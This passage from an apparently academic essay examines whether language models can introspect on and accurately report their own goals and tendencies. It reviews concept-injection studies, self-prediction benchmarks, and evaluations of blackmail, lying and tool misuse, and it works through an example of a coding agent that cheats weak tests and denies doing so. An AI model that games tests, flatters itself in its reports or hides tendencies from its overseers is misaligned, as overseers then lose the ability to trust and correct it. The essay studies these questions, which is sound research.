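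The claim about weights concerns language models as they are now built. Engineers could instead design an agent with a component that kept a representation of its goal constantly active and fed it into every decision. The goal would then always be occurring, so it could represent itself. I think this objection succeeds against any version of the argument that covers all possible AI systems. However, the representation is the agent's goal only if it controls what the agent does. If the rest of the system has learned to ignore it, the agent would be aware of a representation that isn't its goal. Whether the representation has control depends on what would happen in other situations, and Kriegel thinks nobody is directly aware of that sort of power. The engineers might know from the design that it has control. They would then have good reason to believe the agent's report, but their reason would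 come from the design, not from the agent's awareness.

Boyle or Shoemaker could say that a rational AI system wouldn't need Kriegel's kind of awareness, because a rational being's beliefs and intentions already involve some knowledge of themselves. If that is right, the conclusion still stands, because the knowledge comes from being rational and not from self-representing activations. That knowledge also might not cover the tendency that worries the customer. If the agent reasons "the tests must pass, so I'll return the expected values", then passing the tests is a goal it reasons from, and Boyle could say that it is implicitly aware of having that goal. But training might also leave an agent with a bias towards shortcuts that never figures in its reasoning, much like Juliet's bias in grading, and neither account covers such a bias.

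### Planting a concept and asking about it

An AI system could still report its passing states accurately. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found some evidence of this using a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stands for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The word "bread" wasn't in the text, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading.

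Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1, with 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported a detection before mentioning the word, and identified the right concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. With no injection, the nine models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

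Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had evidently affected the answer, but the model didn't report it.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that notices from its own output that it keeps writing about bread doesn't qualify. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not just from an impulse to say a particular word. Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't shown this last condition directly. His evidence for it is indirect: an impulse to say "bread" wouldn't explain why a model says "yes, I detect something".

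Another of his experiments comes closer to reports about aims. He asked a model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word like "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the pattern for that word while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often claimed to have meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the forced word did not have this effect.

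Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said no, but it was more likely to say yes if he had also injected a representation of the word into its earlier activations. This suggests that models can consult earlier activations when they answer questions about what they intended. But Lindsey had chosen the word himself, so when a model claimed the word as its own, it was relying on a planted record. People surveyed in a park made a similar mistake when they defended answers they hadn't given.

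### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported a detection in 54% of usable answers and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But neither model identified the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", and the others also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

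Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't identify what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it may be because the injection made it more likely to mention that concept. To test this, they made the injected word appear as the model's own reply earlier in the conversation. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11.

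Some of the detection is doubtful too. At one of the settings the researchers considered most favourable, Qwen also claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands. In 16% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still believe it has some genuine ability to detect injected thoughts, because it claimed to detect them more often than it made these other claims.

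If they are right, the ability would be of little use for reporting goals. The customer wants to know what the coding agent's goals are, and she can't learn that from "something about my processing is unusual."

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what models detect in Lindsey's experiment, because "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers added a third possible answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed at about chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

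Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better, so the models may not have needed access to their activations. In a similar comparison, people choosing homes to rent did better than informed observers, but these models did not do better than the classifiers.

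The critics don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. A woman with a fever may notice that she feels odd without knowing whether the cause is illness or bad news, and she has still noticed something about herself. But Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. Such a program would very often be right without representing its own states in any interesting sense.

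### How the reports arise

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) later looked for what produces these answers inside Gemma3-27B, another model with public weights. They found components soon after the point of injection that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

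The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In a different model, false alarms nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Zou and colleagues used a task that is easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Three small models named the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten places. However, the researchers had selected concepts that the models could locate well. One group of components affected whether the model reported any place, and another helped determine which place it named. When the two groups carried signals from injections at different places, the model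 usually named the place signalled by the second group.

This is better evidence of access to an internal change than a yes-or-no answer, but the task may be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. Even with the random weights the model had before training, the classifier was right 37% of the time, against 11% for chance. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could learn to report it without being able to inspect its own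 processing more generally.

Whether a model reports its internal states accurately also depends on its training and on the wording of the prompt. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activation associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues studied a Qwen model that normally denied injections even though its middle layers carried clear signs of them. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. So if the coding agent denies any inclination to cut corners, the denial may reflect how it has learned to talk about itself more than its internal state.

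### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for reportable states that arise in ordinary processing, rather than from artificially injected patterns. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chances of producing each token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to identify what an activation disposes the model to say in general, not only in the present context. Researchers can then translate a model's activations into a short list of words, many of which the model may never output.

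These representations also seem to contribute to the model's reasoning. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations as it reads a Spanish passage. Claude then answers that the passage is in French and that the country's old currency was the franc, but it continues writing in Spanish. Its automatic processing evidently relies on something else. For example, models count the characters in a line, but this count normally isn't among the reportable representations unless a task requires it.

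In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, the method revealed apparent signs of intention. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one disposed to write malicious code. This supports the objection that models sometimes represent what they are pursuing. "Trick" might likewise appear when the coding agent writes a shortcut, but the word alone wouldn't show whether it concerned what the agent was doing or what it suspected the customer of doing. The agent also might not mention it when asked. And there is no obvious reason that a tendency to exploit weak tests would appear while the agent was translating a menu.

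Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the concepts that had become active after training largely undid the improvement. This is a little like McGeer's idea that people make their avowals come true. The result suggests that training can bring a model's statements and behaviour closer together, but it doesn't show that a model's existing statements about its goals are accurate.

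Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any subjective experience. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for both reasoning and report, which is roughly what Block means by access consciousness. They remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, the kind Kriegel's theory is about.

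### Whether any of these activations represents itself

A model's report of an activation doesn't show that the activation represents itself. Singh and colleagues write that a state that merely varies along with another "is not thereby *about* it". When a model labels a film review as negative, the label depends on the model's activations, as all its outputs do, but nobody takes the label to describe them.

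The mechanisms researchers have found also don't look like self-representation. An injected pattern affects one set of components, which affects another, which affects the answer. If a later state represents the injected pattern, one state represents another, as in Rosenthal's theory or Armstrong's scanner. Kriegel could count the pattern and the later state as parts of a single state, but then he would face Levine's objection again.

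Reports alone probably cannot show whether an activation represents itself or a later component monitors it. A model produces a report by further computation on the state it describes, so either kind of activation could lead to exactly the same words.

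## Tests of whether language models know their own tendencies

A customer who asks a coding agent about its goal may only want to know whether the answer "My goal is to write correct code" predicts the code it will write, regardless of whether any of its activations represent themselves. Researchers can test this by comparing how a model describes its tendencies with counts of what it does. Interpreting a match is harder, because a model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. For example, a model that says it sometimes states falsehoods will be right, because all language models do.

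### What would count as self-knowledge

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient standard under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. One of their examples fails this test. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. The most likely explanation is that it was imitating what human writers say.

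They accept an example about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature makes its text more erratic, so it can guess the setting from what it has written. Gemini Pro 1.0, running at a low temperature, noted that its recent responses had been consistent and estimated that its temperature was relatively low. The setting was causally linked to the report through its effect on the text.

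In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this is too lenient. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her fever caused it, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

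One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence, sometimes with an instruction to make it factual or "crazy", and then judged whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than other models shown the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

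Under the stricter standard, a model would stop introspecting if engineers found an easy way to read the same state from outside. This is odd, because Marta would still be introspecting her aches if somebody invented a cheap brain scanner. But the standard is a sensible test of whether the model is worth asking. If the coding agent kept notes of its shortcuts and consulted them before answering, its report would be accurate and the shortcuts would have caused it, but the customer could learn just as much by reading the notes herself.

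One way to apply the stricter standard is to have a second model make the same predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict features of its own replies, such as whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option in response to a given prompt. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's on tasks that neither model had seen in training.

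This is good evidence of privileged access, but perhaps only to single replies. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally compute its reply to the prompt and then identify the relevant property of that reply. This method would predict what the model would do on one occasion, but not how often it does that sort of thing. The models also had trouble predicting their own behavior on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

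### Tendencies that researchers trained in

It is easier to test whether a model knows its own tendency when researchers have trained that tendency into it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a broad tendency, such as choosing risky options. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that these models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy, without hints in the prompt. A model that had learned to gamble called itself risk-seeking, which it couldn't have read in its training examples because they contained only choices. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks might also train it to describe itself as risk-seeking, without any introspection.

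Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small a change to a model is enough. They trained Gemma-2-9B to make risky economic choices, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B to play a game in which it tries to make somebody say a secret word without saying the word itself or revealing its purpose. Instead of retraining all the weights, they left them fixed and added a small adapter. A layer that had computed Wx from an input x now computed

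> h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where W is the original grid of weights, α sets the strength of the change, and r is its rank. With r = 1, A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. A turns the input into one number, and B is a fixed direction in which the layer's output moves by that amount. If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, it contains 16 million weights, whereas a rank-one adapter contains 8,000.

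One such adapter in one layer was enough to produce answers that Bozoukov and colleagues classed as self-aware: 100% of the gambling model's answers about itself and 85% of the insecure coder's. For the game, which comes closest to testing whether a model can state its aim, the figures were 66% when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". A much larger adapter across all layers scored 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%, in the same order. They also reproduced most of the effect by adding one constant pattern to the activations, without changing the weights.

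The result makes these self-descriptions seem like weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A single push towards risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. That may meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion, since the push causes the report, but the same push might also make the model say that people in general prefer risk. Bozoukov and colleagues' example questions are all about "you", so they don't distinguish a change in how the model represents itself from a change in how it talks about risk.

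Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, and that a pattern for one produced few self-aware answers about the other. They conclude that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" rather than have a unified self-awareness. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two tendencies with different contents should have different directions, and the weights that the adapter left unchanged could still contain a shared mechanism for reading them.

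Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models know their tendencies in finer detail. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

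In new choices, the weights the models used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate conversation, to make a choice as Macbeth but to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices, because no choices were in view.

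Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half. For 100 new characters whose weights nobody had trained in, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, it raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these untrained weights presumably reflect ordinary ideas about what such a person would want, and another model might have predicted them just as well. The study of people choosing homes used informed observers to address this problem. Plunkett and colleagues had no such comparison for the untrained weights, and they leave open whether their models introspect at all.

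### Predicting behaviour across nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, supply the missing comparison for tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained in. They used nine evaluations, which measured:

- demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and the like
- misuse of tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back
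- choosing an exam answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's policy while acting as its agent
- handing an airline customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking and letting someone die in staged scenarios

Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each. In the pushback evaluation, for example, each exam subject is a condition, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject. The model then predicted its own rates and was scored by the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it did well if it knew which conditions made the behaviour most likely. When Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, it scored nothing, because its predictions didn't distinguish between subjects.

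Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode. The average correlations were as follows.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
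|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
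| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so it is safest to assume that asking about AI agents in general works equally well. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's past rates to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet predicted the remaining rates better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27), so it would be hard to tell from the answers which model had given them.

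These comparisons mean little if all models behave alike, because no model then has distinctive tendencies to know about. Blandfort and Pawar use two correlations to estimate how much of the variation in a model's rates could be specific to that model. The first is between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates. The second is a ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given measurement noise. If the first is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, other models account for (0.6/0.9)² = 0.44 of the reliable variation, and the remaining 0.56 could be specific to the model.

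By this measure, about 0.04 of the variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, compared with about 0.97 in the agentic policy tests. But in the agentic tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction, so its behaviour would have been hard for anyone to predict. The bias evaluation is a fairer test because much of the variation was specific to the model and the model saw all the relevant information. In that evaluation, the model's answers about itself scored 0.26, the same as its answers about AI agents in general.

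There is one hint of self-knowledge: when a model had seen the exact items, its answers about itself correlated weakly with its behavior even after controlling for how other models behaved (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly for bias and pushback. But Blandfort and Pawar warn that this could also reflect skill at reading the items.

Models predicted more flattering results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On exam accuracy, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves a little less weight than their planned comparisons.

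The larger models did not do detectably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement with scale. Several of the larger models also behaved so well on the agentic tests that there was no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that these models may have recognised the tests, most of which are public.

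### Why a rate might be hard to report

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They add that training can teach a model to report a property of a single reply, because the forward pass that produces the reply represents that property. No single forward pass represents a rate across many contexts, which they say "exists only procedurally, as the policy in the weights".

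This is close to the argument that self-representing activations would not reveal a model's goals. It also explains why Binder and colleagues had more success with single replies. But the explanation can't hold for every tendency, because the pattern that Bozoukov and colleagues added to make a model take risks was present in every forward pass, including when the model described itself. If a tendency is uniform, each forward pass may well contain some sign of it.

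A patchy profile is different because a model that gives in to pushback on 30% of law questions and 12% of chemistry questions needn't have anything active that indicates both figures when someone asks about them. Plunkett's characters look patchy too, but a model choosing a condo as Macbeth has to use all five of Macbeth's weights at once, so it could report them from a single pass.

So the studies may not conflict, and they also measure different things. Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether a model could name the direction of its tendency, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's correlation measures whether it can rank the conditions in which it misbehaves. A model that correctly thought it gave in more than other models, but didn't know on which subjects, would score zero on the second measure.

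An experiment could separate the possible explanations. Researchers could take several copies of one model and train some to cave equally often on every subject, and others to cave at rates chosen at random for each subject. They would then ask each copy about its own rates, the other copies' rates and those of AI agents in general, and ask the same questions of a copy without this training, which would report on its natural rates. If copies could report an even tendency but not an uneven one, however it arose, that would support the forward-pass explanation. If they could report uneven rates that researchers had trained in, but not natural ones, fine-tuning must add something to the model that ordinary training doesn't.

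The questions about other copies and AI agents in general matter most, because they test whether a copy has learned something about itself in particular. If a copy that had learned to give in on law questions said that all AI systems do this, it would have learned only about the behavior.

### Stated preferences and conduct

Goals are closer to preferences than to rates of misbehaviour, and models state preferences very consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

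In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the preferences language models report predict their behavior. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between two entities at a time, from a list of 72 that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities the user should give to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models also refused more often to advise on donations to entities they ranked low.

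But the models performed hardly any better for the entities they preferred. The researchers gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, but in one of these, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. One model did worse for entities it preferred, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

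The strong correlation with advice is less informative than it looks, because recommending an entity is much like saying one prefers it. The reading questions are a better test of whether the models have goals, and the preferences mostly had little effect on those answers. Slama and colleagues caution that training to be helpful may have pushed the models to answer as well as they could, no matter who would benefit. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. A preference that has little effect on a quick answer might have more effect on an agent with time to plan.

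How well statements match choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value from each pair, the correlation between its ranking and its choices was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers counted only its definite answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many of them did so nearly all the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

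So there may often be no definite ranking for a model to report, just as there may be no definite answer to what Juliet believes. "It depends" may then be the accurate answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what the model will do.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. For most models, this didn't bring their choices into line with their rankings, and Claude models' choices matched their rankings less well afterwards. If stating a value commits a model to it, the reminder ought to have made the choices match better.

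### Ignorance and insincerity

A model that denies a tendency it has could be ignorant, meaning it has no usable information about the tendency, or insincere, meaning it has the information but answers otherwise. Better questions or incentives might get an insincere model to report the tendency, but an ignorant model lacks the information to do so.

Many of the models' wrong predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study were flat denials. Even when given the complete blackmail and leaking scenarios, models predicted 0% almost every time. To test whether the models were withholding something, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique called a list experiment. In a list experiment, one group of people reports how many items on a list they have done, without saying which. Another group gets the same list with "taken a bribe" added. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30%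 have presumably taken a bribe, although nobody has admitted it.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, and the estimates did not correlate with behaviour (correlation 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10). This counts against the idea that the models knew their tendencies and would reveal them if they could do so deniably. But the technique assumes that respondents count honestly, and a model that habitually denies misconduct could leave the item out of its count.

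Other results suggest that models leave some knowledge out of their self-reports, but that this knowledge isn't about themselves. On the test of tool misuse, direct self-reports had no correlation with behaviour. The correlation was 0.26 when the question was about AI agents in general, and 0.21 when the model had to say in which of two situations it was more likely to misbehave. So the models had some idea of which situations were dangerous, but the direct question suppressed it. Most likely, models have general knowledge that they don't apply to themselves, and they don't know what makes them different from other models. Blandfort and Pawar say their experiments can't fully rule out strategic misreporting.

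A false explanation needn't be insincere either. One of the models in Slama and colleagues' study was more likely to refuse to answer a reading question, on the ground that answering would be cheating, when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low. A person who did this might be hiding a grudge, but the model might equally have had no information about why it refused, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them.

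Researchers could look for signs in a model's activations that its denial of a tendency is insincere. They could train one classifier to predict the model's behavior from its activations during the denial, and another to predict the same behavior from a second model's activations in response to the same question. If the first classifier predicted better, the model's activations would contain information specific to the model that its denial left out. This wouldn't show that the model could use the information in its answer, since a model can also fail to report an injected concept that leaves a clear trace in its activations.

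### Training models to own up

Developers might reward models for disclosing misconduct or hidden aims, but the effect would depend on why the models deny them. Suppose a company trains the coding agent to admit unrelated factual mistakes, and it then starts describing its shortcuts accurately. The training contained no information about shortcuts, so the agent probably already knew about them and had been withholding that information. If its reports improve only after training on records of its shortcuts, it more likely hadn't known about them.

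An agent can admit to a shortcut it has just taken, or to a hidden aim in its instructions, by reading the text in its context. Such admissions would be valuable to a customer who lacks the time to read it all, but an agent could make them perfectly without knowing how often it takes shortcuts.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their own tendencies by training them on records of their behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The gains were also narrow, since training on rates didn't improve predictions about exact items, and training on single replies didn't improve predictions about general tendencies.

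In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) discusses the same difficulty for reports of internal states. Some models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Geiping trained such models to say which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word, and reports that they learned to do it. A model with 256 experts per layer could rarely get this right by guessing. Training changes the weights, so a label computed at the start soon describes a state the model is no longer in, and the model can then match the label only by inferring it from the text. Geiping therefore recomputes the labels from the current version of the model.

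In principle, developers could do the same for tendencies by measuring the agent's behaviour after each round of training and continuing until its description matched its behaviour. This would take much more computation, since checking an expert takes one forward pass and checking a tendency may take hundreds of tasks. The agent could succeed either by learning to describe its shortcuts or by no longer taking them, which would be even better for the customer. But if the measurements covered only tasks on which shortcuts were easy to catch, the agent could pass and still take shortcuts elsewhere.

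Geiping notes that some researchers instead train an add-on that describes a model without being part of it. An accurate add-on would help the customer measure the agent, but she still wouldn't know whether to believe what the agent says about itself.

### How much a denial is worth

Suppose the customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a tendency to cheat on weak tests. She asks the agent, and it says that it doesn't. Suppose also that 98% of agents with the tendency would deny it, as would 99% of agents without it. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with nearly every model denying misconduct.

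If 200 of 1,000 agents have a tendency, and 196 of those 200 deny it along with 792 of the other 800, then 196 of the 988 agents that deny the tendency have it, or 19.8%. The likelihood ratio of a denial is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, so a denial barely lowers the probability that an agent has the tendency from the initial 20%.

Asking again hardly helps. Ten denials would lower her estimate only to about 18% even if they were independent evidence, and they aren't, because the same habit of denial produces all of them. She would learn more from an admission. Four agents with the tendency and eight without it say they have it, so an admission would raise the probability to a third, but she would hear one only about once in 80 conversations.

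A denial would be stronger evidence that an agent lacks the tendency if agents with the tendency usually admitted it. If training reduced their denial rate from 98% to 30% and left the other agents unchanged, 60 of 852 denials would come from agents with the tendency, and her probability that an agent denying the tendency had it would fall to 7%. To rely on that figure, she would need to know the denial rate among agents whose tendency arose in the same way as this one's might have. Rates from agents that researchers trained to have the tendency could be a poor guide if trained-in tendencies are easier to report.

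She could also give the agent a task with a weak test and read its code. Suppose agents with the tendency cheat on 80% of such tasks and other agents on 2%. Of the 1,000 agents, 40 with the tendency and 784 without it would write honest code, so one honest result would lower her estimate that the agent has the tendency from 20% to about 5%. This is a much larger drop than ten denials could produce, provided the agent doesn't realise it is being evaluated.
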